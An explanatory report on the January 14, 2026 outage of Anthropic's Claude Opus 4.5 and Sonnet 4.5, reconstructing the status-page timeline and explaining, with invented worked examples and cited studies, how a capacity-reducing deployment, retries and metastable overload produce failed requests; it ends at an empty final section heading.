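# The Claude Outage of January 14, 2026

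## How Claude answers a request, and how a request fails

On January 14, 2026, requests to two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed more often than usual for several hours. According to the incident report on Anthropic's status page, *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026), a software change had reduced the number of requests the company's servers could handle, and the company ended the disruption by undoing the change.

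Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models, which are programs that take in text and write a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Both models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, were under four months old at the time of the outage. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 2025, according to *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's model catalogue, and Opus 4.5 on November 24, according to TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). The company sold both mainly for writing software, operating a computer and running agents, which are programs that let a model work through a long task in many steps. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Anthropic reported seeing the model stay on a complex task for more than 30 hours. A job that long sends many requests, so an outage is more likely to interrupt it than to interrupt a single question.

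Opus 4.5 was the stronger and more expensive of the two. Anthropic priced it at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a third of the price of Opus 4.1, and lifted the Opus-specific usage caps in its apps, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. Both changes encouraged heavier use. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as the current models as of December 2026. Its *Model deprecations* lists Sonnet 4.5 as retired on November 30 and Opus 4.5 as under notice of retirement.

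Anthropic listed three products under the January 14 incident. Claude.ai is the chat website. The Claude API (application programming interface) lets other programs send text to Claude and receive its replies. Claude Code is a programming tool in which Claude reads and edits a developer's code. Many people also use Claude through downstream services, other companies' products that send their users' requests to Claude. Customers' comments in the Opus 4.5 launch post mention two of these, the code editor Cursor and the note-taking app Notion.

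### The path of a request

Anthropic has disclosed only parts of its serving system. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), written by engineers at Microsoft, divides a comparable system into a gateway, a load balancer and an inference engine. The parts Anthropic has disclosed fit that outline reasonably well.

Suppose a developer's program asks Opus 4.5 to find a bug. The request carries the text, the name of the model and a limit on the length of the reply. It first reaches the gateway, the service's entry point. Cloudflare, a company that handles internet traffic for other firms, runs part of Claude's gateway. Anthropic's *HTTP errors* explains that if a request is too large (over 32 megabytes, for ordinary requests in late 2025), Cloudflare rejects it before it reaches Anthropic's API servers. A gateway usually also checks that the sender has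 a valid key and hasn't used up an allowance.

The request then reaches the load balancer, the software that decides which inference server receives it. Microsoft's version runs health probes, small regular checks on whether a server still works, and accounts for how much spare capacity each group of chips has. It also bundles requests into batches, because a server can work on many at once. Anthropic has a load balancer too. Its *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), a report on a failure two days before the outage, mentions both a "load balancing system" and "inference servers".

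The load balancer can't always pick the emptiest server. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps a public list of what Anthropic has disclosed about its systems, notes that the company pins a user's session to a specific server. This lets the server reuse its KV cache, a store of intermediate results for text the model has already processed. If the next message in a conversation went to a different server, that server would have to compute those results again.

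The inference server computes the reply. It is a machine, or a group of machines, that holds the trained model in memory, and "inference" means running that model, as opposed to training it. The server reads the prompt and produces the reply one token at a time. Often it streams the reply, sending each piece as soon as it is ready. Simon Willison (2024) quotes a comment in which Jason Clinton of Anthropic described tens of thousands of identical servers, each loading the same unchanging model file. That was at the time of Claude 3, and the number has presumably grown a great deal since.

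### Why one model can fail while another works

A server that holds Opus in memory must load a different, very large file before it can answer a request for Sonnet. Providers therefore give each model its own pool of servers, and spare capacity in one pool can't immediately handle another pool's requests.

Anthropic hasn't published a map of its pools, but its incident reports make most sense if the pools exist. The clearest evidence is Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026), about errors on January 21, a week after the outage. The company attributed them to too little computing capacity "allocated to meet demand" for that one model, and fixed them by adding servers. Other incidents are weaker evidence, because a software fault in one model would look similar from outside. On January 7, Opus 4.5 failed but Sonnet didn't, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on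 Opus 4.5* (2026). Three days later, errors affected only the version of Sonnet that accepts very long texts, up to a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026). Lockwood's list says Anthropic sets aside separate groups of chips for long inputs, which would explain this narrower failure.

This kind of separation contains a lot of damage. In the Microsoft study, about 96% of 156 serious incidents hit a single endpoint, the address at which one deployed model takes requests. But separation doesn't protect against a fault in something that all the pools share. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) reports that Opus 4.5 and the Sonnet models failed together on December 14, 2025, because a network error dropped their traffic on its way to the servers. The list of models that fail together is therefore weak evidence of where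 a fault lies. Two models failing at once, as on January 14, could mean a change that reached both pools or one to something they shared.

### Chips and sales channels

Claude runs on Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic confirmed this in September 2025 while explaining bugs that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the passage. Using all three gives Anthropic more sources of computing power. Anthropic (2026) announced that by April 2026 it was using over a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, but did not give separate figures for the two uses.

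Engineers have to check any infrastructure change on all three platforms, InfoQ points out, because the platforms behave differently and need different tuning. Todd Underwood, who used to lead reliability at Anthropic, also spoke of deployment difficulties across the three chip types, according to Runtime's *Anthropic is still struggling with Claude reliability*. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which chips the January 14 change affected.

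Customers can also buy access to Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Opus 4.5 was available on all three from its first day, and by April 2026 more than 100,000 customers ran Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Anthropic's entry for January 14 covers only its own three products, so it doesn't show whether the outage affected customers who used the same models through a cloud company.

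### Capacity, deployments and rollbacks

Serving capacity is the number of requests that all working inference servers for a model can handle at once. Subtract current demand and what remains is the headroom:

headroom = serving capacity − current demand

A hypothetical pool of servers that can handle 5,000 requests at once and currently has 4,000 has a headroom of 1,000. Headroom can run out because users send more requests or because servers stop working. Both look the same to users, but a provider short of servers has to find more, while a provider whose own change disabled servers can try reversing that change.

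A deployment puts a new version of software or configuration onto the machines that serve users. Ranganathan and colleagues separate the parts of Microsoft's system that carry requests from a "control plane" that manages the settings for traffic flow, load balancing and inference engine startup. A deployment can change any of these settings without changing the model. Anthropic called the January 14 change a "service deployment", which could describe many kinds of change.

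A rollback undoes a deployment by returning to the previous version. It is attractive in an emergency because engineers don't have to understand the fault first. They only need good reason to think the latest change caused it and an old version they can still restore.

The error rate is the share of requests that return an error instead of an answer. If 50 requests in 1,000 fail, the error rate is 5%. No large service gets this to zero, so companies call error rates "elevated" when they rise above the usual level, whether to 3% or to 80%. Availability, or uptime, is the share of a period in which a service worked. Many requests may still succeed during an outage like this one, so computing availability requires deciding how many must fail before the service counts as not working.

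### Three ways to be refused

When a request to the API fails, the developer's program receives a three-digit code. By web convention, codes in the 400s mean the problem is with the request or the account behind it, and codes in the 500s mean the problem is with the service. Three codes matter most here, and this report uses their definitions from Anthropic's documentation in late 2025.

Code 429 means a customer has hit a rate limit. Anthropic caps how much each customer may use the API, and a customer who goes over the cap gets this code even if the servers have plenty of room. A sudden jump in one organization's traffic can also trigger it. A program that saved up its work during an outage and sent it all at once afterward could in principle get 429 errors too.

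Code 529 means that the API is temporarily overloaded, through no fault of the customer. Anthropic explained that such errors can occur when traffic is high across all users. Losing servers while traffic stays constant should also overload the API, so a developer can't tell from a 529 alone whether traffic has surged or part of the service has failed.

Code 500 covers any unexpected error inside Anthropic's systems. A crashed server might produce it, and so can a capacity problem that the load balancer hasn't detected. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the many 500 errors in Microsoft's incidents to gaps in monitoring, which let requests go to engines that couldn't serve them. A pool that loses servers should therefore return a mix of 529s and 500s. Anthropic hasn't published the mix for January 14.

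Retries and streaming make failures harder to count. A retry is a repeat of a failed request, usually sent automatically by the user's software. According to the current version of Anthropic's documentation, *Claude API errors*, the company's official software kit for developers retries most temporary failures twice by default, waiting longer before each attempt. One question from a user can thus reach Anthropic as three requests, and if the third succeeds, the user sees a delay but no error. With streaming, the server sends code 200, which means success, when it starts a reply, but the reply can still break off partway. A count based only on the codes would miss that failure.

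### How to read a status page entry

A status page is the public page on which a company logs failures of its service. Claude's runs on Statuspage, a product of the software company Atlassian, as the terms of use on Anthropic's *Claude Status* show. An employee opens an entry, gives it a title, marks the products concerned and posts short messages as the work goes on. Atlassian's *Tutorial* on these entries defines four built-in stages:

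- **Investigating**: the company knows of a possible problem and is looking into it.
- **Identified**: it has found the problem.
- **Monitoring**: it thinks it has a solution and is watching whether the solution works.
- **Resolved**: it considers the incident over.

The status entry for the January 7 failure of Opus 4.5 went through the four stages in order. Anthropic posted "investigating" at 09:09 UTC, "identified" at 09:22, "monitoring" at 09:28 and "resolved" at 10:04, 55 minutes after the first post. Entries for longer incidents also include messages marked "update", which add a note without changing the stage. If a fix fails, staff can set the entry back to an earlier stage.

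The times on Anthropic's status entries are when somebody posted a message, not when the errors began or stopped. In the December 14 incident, Anthropic posted at 22:51 UTC that service had fully recovered at 22:43. The gap can be larger at the start of an incident, because somebody has to notice the errors before posting about them. The wording may also be imprecise. Statuspage comes with a sample template titled "Elevated Errors", and much of the text in Anthropic's entries is identical from one incident to the next, so a sentence such as "a fix has been implemented" may just be the closest stock phrase.

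Some entries gain a fifth part, the postmortem, which Anthropic writes after the failure has ended to explain it. Software companies often write a detailed postmortem for their own staff, but Atlassian's *Incident management for high-velocity teams* describes public versions as less common. The January 7 and January 10 entries have none. When Anthropic adds one, it usually writes a few sentences that describe what users experienced, give a cause in general terms, and promise improvement. Its long account of the 2025 quality bugs was an exception, and in it Anthropic said that "we don't typically share this level of technical detail". The postmortem for January 14 is of the usual kind, three sentences long, and Anthropic posted it less than an hour and a half after declaring the incident resolved.

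## January 14, 2026, hour by hour

Anthropic opened its status entry at 08:34 UTC on a Wednesday. It was early afternoon in India and just past midnight at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Over the next seven hours or so, Anthropic posted to the entry 13 times, including the postmortem. Most of the posts are a single stock sentence, so their order and times are more informative than their wording.

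| UTC | San Francisco | India | Stage | What Anthropic posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:34 | 00:34 | 14:04 | Investigating | It is investigating the issue |
| 08:45 | 00:45 | 14:15 | Identified | It has identified the issue and is implementing a fix |
| 09:34 | 01:34 | 15:04 | Monitoring | It is rolling out a fix and monitoring the results |
| 09:52 | 01:52 | 15:22 | Update | It is still monitoring |
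| 10:16 | 02:16 | 15:46 | Identified | It has identified the issue and is implementing a fix |
| 10:24, 10:46, 11:22, 12:41 | 02:24 to 04:41 | 15:54 to 18:11 | Update | It is still working on a fix (the same sentence four times) |
| 13:31 | 05:31 | 19:01 | Monitoring | It has implemented a fix and is monitoring the results |
| 14:06 | 06:06 | 19:36 | Update | It is still monitoring |
| 14:17 | 06:17 | 19:47 | Resolved | The incident is over |
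| 15:44 | 07:44 | 21:14 | Postmortem | The cause, in three sentences |

### The first hour

For the first hour, the outage looked like an ordinary short incident. Anthropic marked it "identified" after 11 minutes and was rolling out a fix by 09:34. If that fix had worked, the outage would have lasted about an hour, close to the length of the 55-minute Opus 4.5 failure on January 7.

The errors must have started before 08:34, but perhaps not long before. In a Hacker News comment on the December 14 outage, Alex Palcuie, an engineer on Anthropic's reliability team, said that people in the job develop an instinct to open an incident "as soon as user impact begins". In a later incident, on June 16, 2026, Anthropic published its first post at 17:29 UTC and logged the start of the errors as 17:23. A similar delay on January 14 would put the first errors at around 08:28, though one incident is weak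 evidence for an estimate.

Identifying the cause in 11 minutes would be quick compared with December, when it took about 75 minutes from the first effect on users, according to a second Anthropic engineer in the same discussion. That engineer also said the company's internal review would focus partly on "better visibility into high-impact infrastructure changes". A month later, an infrastructure change caused an outage, and Anthropic reported finding the cause much faster. The work on visibility may have helped. It is also possible that the engineers settled on a cause too early, which is hard to dismiss given what happened at 10:16.

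Palcuie's March 2026 talk in London, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, helps explain how that could happen. Palcuie said that Anthropic constantly releases new versions of services, configuration changes and feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), which makes it hard to tell which change set off an incident. Anthropic therefore keeps an internal record of the larger changes, and an engineer can ask Claude which of them happened around the time the errors began. Claude may find several candidates and put too much weight on one. If a suspect change is easy to undo, Palcuie advises undoing it and checking whether the errors fall, because this is faster than proving the cause first.

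Under that approach, "identified" can mean that engineers have a likely cause. Palcuie didn't discuss January 14 in the talk, so it's only a guess that the 08:45 post used the word this way.

It was the middle of the night in California, but a lack of staff was probably not the problem. Palcuie said the London team hands over on-call duty to the West Coast at 6 p.m. London time (18:00 UTC in January). If that arrangement was already in place, the whole outage fell within London's working day.

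### Back to "identified"

At 10:16, Anthropic changed the entry's status from "monitoring" back to "identified" and repeated its sentence from 08:45 word for word. This suggests that the first fix, announced at 09:34, had failed or only partly worked. Anthropic has never said which.

It could have happened in at least three ways. The engineers may have identified the wrong change at first, in which case they found the faulty deployment only at about 10:16, an hour and 42 minutes after the first post. They may have identified the right change but failed to undo it everywhere. Or the fix may have worked for only some users, or for only one of the two models.

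The wording of Anthropic's posts slightly favors the explanation that the 09:34 fix was unfinished, rather than a fix for the wrong problem. At 09:34 Anthropic posted that a fix "is being rolled out", which describes work still in progress. At 13:31 it posted that a fix "has been implemented", the stock phrase it also used on January 21 and June 16. Somebody probably chose the earlier wording on purpose, since it departs from the usual text. But a person could also write "being rolled out" about a fix for the wrong problem.

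The same sequence of posts appeared on June 16, apparently because the first fix worked for most of the affected models but not all. Anthropic moved that entry to "monitoring" at 18:00 UTC and back to "identified" at 18:15. When it closed the incident, Anthropic explained that errors had affected all Sonnet and Opus models until 18:00, and that Opus 4.8 then kept failing at about the same rate. A partial fix may also explain the January 14 posts, but Anthropic published no such explanation for that incident.

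Some outside evidence suggests that the errors after 10:16 were real and that Anthropic wasn't just being cautious. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, offers models from several companies. GitHub's *Claude Opus 4.5 model experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports trouble with Opus 4.5 from about 10:20 to 11:25 UTC and attributes it to an "upstream provider". It reports no trouble with any other model, which would fit a fix that had worked for Sonnet but not for Opus. This evidence is weak because GitHub refers to its "providers" of Opus 4.5 in the plural and doesn't name the one at fault, so some or all of the failing requests may have gone through a cloud company.

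### The long wait for a second fix

Anthropic then took 3 hours and 15 minutes to return to "monitoring". It posted four updates in that time, all with the same sentence, and the gaps grew from 8 minutes to 22, then 36, then 79. It didn't say in any of them whether the errors were getting better or worse. A business that depended on Claude would have wanted to know this most, to decide whether to wait or switch to another model.

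Two smaller companies whose products use Claude also opened incidents during this stretch. Intric's was open from 10:55 to 14:27, according to *Elevated error rates in Anthropic Claude models* (2026) on Pingoru, a site that tracks other companies' status pages. BlueFlame AI's was open from 12:06 to 13:34, according to Pingoru's *Claude Partial Outage* (2026).

These times aren't independent enough to measure the outage from outside. BlueFlame closed its incident three minutes after Anthropic announced the fix and gave that announcement as its reason. Its opening time is no better a guide to the errors, because it came three and a half hours after Anthropic's first post. GitHub, Intric and BlueFlame all dated the start of their trouble to after 10:16, which may mean that the second part of the outage was worse than the first. But three companies are too few to show this, and a company may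 also wait to see whether a problem goes away before telling its customers.

Journalists had little information either. The Indian news site NewsBytes published its report at 17:39 Indian time (12:09 UTC), by which time Anthropic had posted eight times. Readers could learn from those posts which two models and which products had problems, that Anthropic had twice announced that it had identified the issue, and that a fix released at 09:34 had not ended the trouble. They could not learn what the issue was.

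*Anthropic's Claude AI down for users due to 'elevated error rates'* (Mishra, 2026), a same-day summary of the NewsBytes report for the news app Inshorts, described Claude as "down", which is stronger than anything in Anthropic's posts. The summary ends by repeating Anthropic's sentence about continuing to work on a fix. The only information it adds to the status entry is a count of more than 1,500 user reports on Downdetector. The cause became public at 21:14 Indian time, more than three and a half hours after NewsBytes published, so people who read only the early coverage would not have seen it.

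### The cause Anthropic gave

Anthropic announced the second fix at 13:31, monitored the results, and declared the incident resolved at 14:17. It published the postmortem at 15:44.

Anthropic attributed the errors in Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 to "a service deployment that temporarily reduced our serving capacity". It said it had identified the deployment, rolled it back and restored full capacity, and that services were normal again "within approximately 4 hours". It also said it was putting safeguards in place to prevent similar disruptions from deployments.

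Anthropic attributed the outage to a change of its own, which it reversed to fix the problem. It did not blame an attack, a cloud supplier or a surge in demand, though it would blame a surge a week later for problems with Sonnet 4.5. There is no particular reason to doubt this account, since it fits the symptoms and a company gains little by inventing a mistake of its own.

The account is harder to match with the timeline. A rollback is supposed to be quick, but Anthropic reached "monitoring" for the last time almost five hours after it began investigating. The engineers may have started the right rollback late, or they may have started it early and capacity was slow to return. Anthropic lists rolling back the deployment and restoring full capacity as separate steps, which would fit a slow return, but the wording of one sentence is weak evidence.

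### Four hours or almost six

The entry covers 5 hours and 43 minutes, from the first post to "resolved". The monitoring service IsDown, which republished Anthropic's posts, rounded this to "about 6 hours" and rated the outage "major". Anthropic's own figure is about 4 hours. Both figures can be right, because an entry stays open while staff check that a fix has worked.

Leaving out the final 46 minutes of checking brings the total down to 4 hours and 57 minutes. Most people would call that five hours, so something else has to account for the rest. The obvious candidate is the period between 09:34 and 10:16, when Anthropic thought that its first fix might have worked. Counting only the time when Anthropic was investigating or working on a fix gives:

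- 08:34 to 09:34: 1 hour
- 10:16 to 13:31: 3 hours 15 minutes
- Total: 4 hours 15 minutes

This is close enough to "approximately 4 hours" to be a plausible reading, but Anthropic never explained how it arrived at its figure.

This reading depends on two assumptions. The first is that errors stopped at about the time Anthropic announced each fix. Where Anthropic has published exact times, this was true of the fix that finally worked. On January 21, errors ended at 15:26, by Anthropic's account, and the "monitoring" post followed at 15:28. The gap was also two minutes on June 16. The second assumption is that service was more or less normal from 09:34 to 10:16. June 16 casts doubt on this, because Opus 4.8 kept failing throughout the 15 minutes that the entry was marked "monitoring". If the same thing happened on January 14, leaving out those 42 minutes makes the outage look shorter than it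 was.

Another explanation is that service recovered well before the 13:31 announcement. Four unbroken hours from the first post would end at 12:34, but at 12:41 Anthropic posted that it was still working on a fix. If "approximately 4" can mean up to four and a half hours, service could have recovered as late as 13:04, about half an hour before the announcement. Staff had already announced one fix too early that morning, so they might well have waited to be surer the second time.

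With a dozen timestamps in this log, some pair could easily be about four hours apart by chance. The time from the second "identified" post to "resolved" is 4 hours and 1 minute, a better match than 4 hours and 15 minutes, but there is no good reason to leave out everything before 10:16. The sum above is attractive mainly because it follows the stages Anthropic set, and the close match adds only a little support.

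### What Anthropic never published

Several basic facts about the outage remain unknown outside the company:

- What the deployment changed, and on which machines.
- How many servers stopped answering requests, or what share of serving capacity Anthropic lost.
- The error rate, for either model and at any point in the day.
- When the errors began and ended.
- Why the 09:34 fix did not end the outage.
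- What the safeguards are, and whether Anthropic finished them. The postmortem describes them as work in progress, and it came a day after the company reported adding safeguards of another kind because of the failures on January 12–13.

Anthropic has disclosed some of these details about other incidents. It gave start and end times for the January 21 incident, and an error rate of around 10% and the times of both phases for the June 16 incident. Anthropic published the January 14 postmortem 87 minutes after the incident closed, and that short interval may explain part of the difference. But it published the January 21 postmortem after only 26 minutes, with more precise times.

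Anthropic staff have sometimes filled such gaps informally. In the Hacker News discussion of the December outage, an Anthropic engineer traced the network error to a mistaken route and admitted that some of the usual remedies "didn't work as expected". When a reader asked for detailed public write-ups like Cloudflare's, the engineer replied that the company was considering it. No comparable staff comment about the January 14 outage is publicly known.

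The closest available explanation is a general comment Palcuie made in March in a Hacker News thread started by timpera (2026), *Claude loses its >99% uptime in Q1 2026*. Asked whether Anthropic often ran out of capacity or planned for headroom, Palcuie replied that the general trend behind the outages was unprecedented growth, and that the company had little time to re-engineer its systems in advance and sometimes had to fix them while they were serving users. Such growth would leave less headroom to absorb a bad deployment, and constant re-engineering would mean more deployments that could go wrong. Either could have contributed to the January 14 outage, but Palcuie did not connect the trend to that day.

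Anthropic probably knows much more than it published. In the London talk, Palcuie described internal postmortems that staff build from chat records and meeting transcripts, with Claude writing a first draft and people checking it. Palcuie also argued that the rollout is never the real cause of an incident, because the company's processes allowed it to happen. By that standard, an explanation of January 14 should start with "a service deployment" and go on to cover how a change that removed so much capacity got past Anthropic's checks and why the company needed two attempts to undo the damage.

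## How losing servers turns into failed requests

Anthropic attributed the outage to a deployment that reduced serving capacity, but did not explain how the deployment did that or why the repair took hours. Engineers understand well how lost capacity generally leads to failed requests, but it is not known how closely the January 14 outage followed that pattern.

### How a deployment can remove capacity

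The simplest way to lose servers is to restart too many at once. A server usually has to restart to run a new version, and it can't answer requests until it is running again. A pool with enough spare capacity can do without a few servers at a time, but a wrong setting can take far more offline. Even a rolling restart, in which servers restart in turn, can go badly. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), a study of public outage reports, lists a partial database outage in 2017 that began with one.

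A new version may also fail to start. The server shuts down the old version, can't run the new one, and stays out of service until someone intervenes. A mistake in the deployment template, the file that describes how to set up a server, is enough to cause this. Deployment templates caused about 26% of the 31 infrastructure failures that Ranganathan and colleagues counted at Microsoft, more than any other single cause.

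A version that starts but runs slower is harder to spot. If 100 servers each drop from 10 requests a second to 7.5, the pool loses as much capacity as if 25 had stopped, but every server still appears to be working.

Finally, a deployment can cause the load balancer to stop sending requests to working servers. This happens if the change breaks the health probes or shortens the time a server has to answer them. The problem can spread if an overloaded server answers its probes late, because the load balancer drops it and the remaining servers become busier and start answering late too.

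Anthropic's phrase "service deployment" fits all four.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Capacity is given in requests per second, which makes the arithmetic simpler than counting requests in progress.

A pool has 100 servers that handle 10 requests a second each, so its capacity is 1,000. Users send 850, which leaves a headroom of 150. A deployment then disables 25 servers. The other 75 can handle 750 requests a second, so 100 of the 850 fail:

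100 / 850 = 11.8%

Losing the first 15 servers causes no errors, because it only uses up the headroom. Each server lost after that adds about 1.2 percentage points to the error rate. Working out how many servers a provider has lost therefore requires knowing its headroom as well as its error rate.

Now suppose that the users' software immediately retries every failed request, up to twice. Let p be the share of attempts that fail. A request fails for good only if all three attempts fail, which happens with probability p³ if each attempt has the same chance. The servers can still produce only 750 answers a second, so:

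850 × (1 − p³) = 750

This gives p = 0.49. A request now takes 1 + p + p² attempts on average, or about 1.73, so the servers receive about 1,470 attempts a second. Nearly half of those attempts fail, but the share of users who fail in the end is still 11.8% if rejecting a request uses no server capacity.

Two retries is realistic, since it was already the default in version 0.75.0 of Anthropic's Python library, which dates from around the time of the outage. The library retries after connection failures, rate-limit errors and every status code from 500 up, including 529. Unlike the software in the example, it waits briefly before each retry.

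According to its current documentation, Claude Code retries temporary failures as many as 10 times, waiting longer each time, before it shows the user an error. If every user's client in the example did the same, p would rise to 0.82 and the servers would receive about 4,240 attempts a second.

Waiting between attempts doesn't necessarily reduce the average number of attempts per request. In a shortage that lasts for hours, software still tries each request the same number of times, only later. Waiting does lower demand if the software holds back new work in the meantime. An agent, for example, usually needs one reply before it can send the next request, so a long wait slows it down.

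### When a failed attempt costs something

Rejecting a request is never quite free. A gateway that turns it away at once does very little work, whereas a server that accepts it, works on it for a minute and then gives up wastes a lot. Suppose that each failed attempt uses a tenth as much server time as an answer. The servers now have to fit both into the same capacity:

850 × (1 − p³) + 0.1 × 850 × (p + p² + p³) = 750

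Here p rises to 0.62, and the share of users who fail roughly doubles.

| Invented case, 75 of 100 servers working | Attempts per second | Answers per second | Users who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries, failures cost nothing | 850 | 750 | 11.8% |
| Two retries, failures cost nothing | 1,470 | 750 | 11.8% |
| No retries, a failure costs a tenth of an answer | 850 | 739 | 13.1% |
| Two retries, a failure costs a tenth of an answer | 1,710 | 643 | 24.3% |

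Neither retries nor the cost of failure does much harm alone. Together they use up capacity that could have produced answers.

With ten retries instead of two, the pool collapses. If every attempt fails, 850 requests a second become 9,350 attempts a second. Handling those failed attempts takes as much work as answering 935 requests a second, which is more than the 75 servers can do.

The pool doesn't recover when the other 25 servers return. Capacity goes back to 1,000 requests a second, but failed attempts use about 830 of that, so the pool answers only about 170. Before the deployment, the same 100 servers answered all 850. Demand would have to fall below about 760 requests a second for the pool to recover without other help.

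A tenth is probably too high for a simple refusal. Anthropic has an error code for "overloaded", which suggests that it deliberately turns away at least some requests, and this should take little computing. Still, the example shows that an overload may continue after its cause is removed.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

Researchers call this a metastable failure. A temporary problem pushes a system into overload, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the problem is gone. The paper that introduced the idea, quoted in Brooker (2021), treats the loop as the root cause rather than the event that triggered it, because many different events can start the same loop.

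Huang and colleagues studied 22 such failures at 11 organizations. Retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers dropped or slowed requests to reduce the load in over 55% of cases. The failures most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, but shorter ones are probably missing because companies mostly publish reports on their worst outages.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of this loop. The simulated server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients give up after 5 seconds and retry up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. The server had still not recovered half an hour later when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it did recover when the queue could hold only 35.

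Most of the difference comes from how long the queue takes to clear. At 10 requests a second, a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, so the server keeps finishing requests that clients have already given up on and sent again. A queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, before clients give up.

Language models are vulnerable to the same loop, and each failed attempt wastes more computation than it would on an ordinary web server. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran a small open model on one GPU at 60% of its capacity, then raised the load to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds. Without retries, service recovered within about nine minutes of the surge. When clients gave up after two minutes and retried up to three times, the server delivered no responses to requests that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge.

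Zhang and Wang found that stopping work on a request as soon as its client leaves didn't restore service in any run with retries. A retry joined the back of a long queue and typically reached the processor less than half a second before its deadline. The server spent 79–85% of its prompt-reading work on requests it later abandoned.

The strength of this loop depends heavily on the two-minute deadline. Anthropic's Python library waits 10 minutes by default, so its users give up less often, and the loop should be weaker for Claude unless developers set a shorter limit.

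Another feedback loop needs no retries. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes tests using recorded agent sessions, in which each request repeats nearly all of the previous one. A server can avoid recomputing the repeated part if the earlier results are still in its KV cache. The researchers doubled the arrival rate for ten minutes. Slower replies kept sessions open longer, the open sessions no longer fitted in the cache, and the server had to recompute what it had lost, which slowed replies further. Over the next hour, newly arriving sessions produced about 88% less useful output than in a run without the surge. When the researchers tried a similar burst and then ended all its sessions at once, service recovered within two minutes.

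The experiment also included a 33% surge in load, and the system recovered within twenty minutes. Losing a quarter of a pool's servers puts a third more load on each of the others, while losing half doubles it. Anthropic sold both affected models for this kind of agent work. But the experiment used one small installation of an open model, and the load that would overwhelm Claude's servers is unknown.

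There is no direct evidence that the January 14 outage was a metastable failure. A metastable failure would fit the return to "identified" after the first fix, but so would an unfinished rollback. The rollback is more likely because Anthropic mentioned only the deployment, its reversal and the restored capacity in its explanation.

### Why capacity comes back slowly

A restarted server has to start its software, load the model and prepare it to run before it can answer anything. Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *InstantInfer*, measured how long this takes for several open models:

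| Model size | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|
| Under 10 billion parameters | 50 seconds |
| About 70 billion | 160 seconds |
| Over 400 billion | 300 seconds |

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and they make up most of the file. Once a model was ready, it began to answer in under a second. Yuan and colleagues note that some configuration changes, such as splitting a model differently across chips, force a full reload, so a deployment can cause this wait even when the model itself hasn't changed.

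Loading the model file can be a small part of startup time. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured starts of 57 to 85 seconds for models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and loading the file took only 5–11% of that time. For one model, loading took 6.9 of 74.3 seconds, while compiling it (translating it into efficient instructions for the chip) took 24.4. Loading appears to take a much larger share in Yuan and colleagues' measurements of a 30-billion-parameter model, where the stage that includes it took 58 of 107 seconds. The results are compatible because Kim and colleagues used smaller models and kept the files on a fast local disk.

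Anthropic hasn't published the size of Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5, and servers with its Google and Amazon chips may restart faster or slower than those with the GPUs in these tests. Still, the measurements suggest that each server restarts in minutes, which wouldn't explain almost five hours of repair unless the servers restarted in small groups. If each restart took five minutes, 100 servers would take 50 minutes to restart ten at a time and more than four hours two at a time.

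The right order of repair depends on what the deployment broke. If the load balancer has wrongly excluded healthy servers, they can return to service almost at once because their models are still in memory. Servers that have crashed can all restart together, because they weren't answering requests. But if the new version is slow, the servers are still answering some requests, so restarting them lowers capacity further. In the earlier example, 100 servers handling 7.5 requests a second each are already 100 requests a second short of demand. Restarting ten of them lowers capacity from 750 to 675 requests a second and raises the share of requests that fail from 11.8% to 20.6% until they return.

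A server also doesn't reach full speed as soon as its model loads, because its KV cache is empty and it must read every ongoing conversation from the beginning. In the agent sessions that Lu and colleagues recorded, the median request was about 25,600 tokens long, and 98% of the tokens repeated the previous request. Reusing earlier results can cut the reading work to as little as a fiftieth, but a newly started server doesn't get that saving until its cache fills. OpenAI's recovery from a June 2025 outage was also slow.

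Demand also continues during a repair, and on January 14 it was probably rising. When Anthropic opened its status entry at 08:34 UTC, it was night in California and 09:34 in Paris and Berlin. By the second fix, it was 08:31 in New York. India's working day was also ending, which would have offset some of the increase. Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages* confirms that demand shifts through the day, but Anthropic doesn't publish its hourly traffic, so the rise is inferred from local times.

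A fixed loss of servers causes more failed requests as demand rises. If demand in the example climbs from 850 to 950 while capacity stays at 750, the share of requests that fail rises from 11.8% to 21.1% without another server failing. The faulty deployment may therefore have happened well before the first errors. A pool that lost capacity overnight could have worked normally until Europe's morning traffic exceeded the capacity that was left. Anthropic hasn't published the time of the deployment, so this is only a possibility, but such a delay would have made the responsible change harder to find.

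### The usual safeguards and their costs

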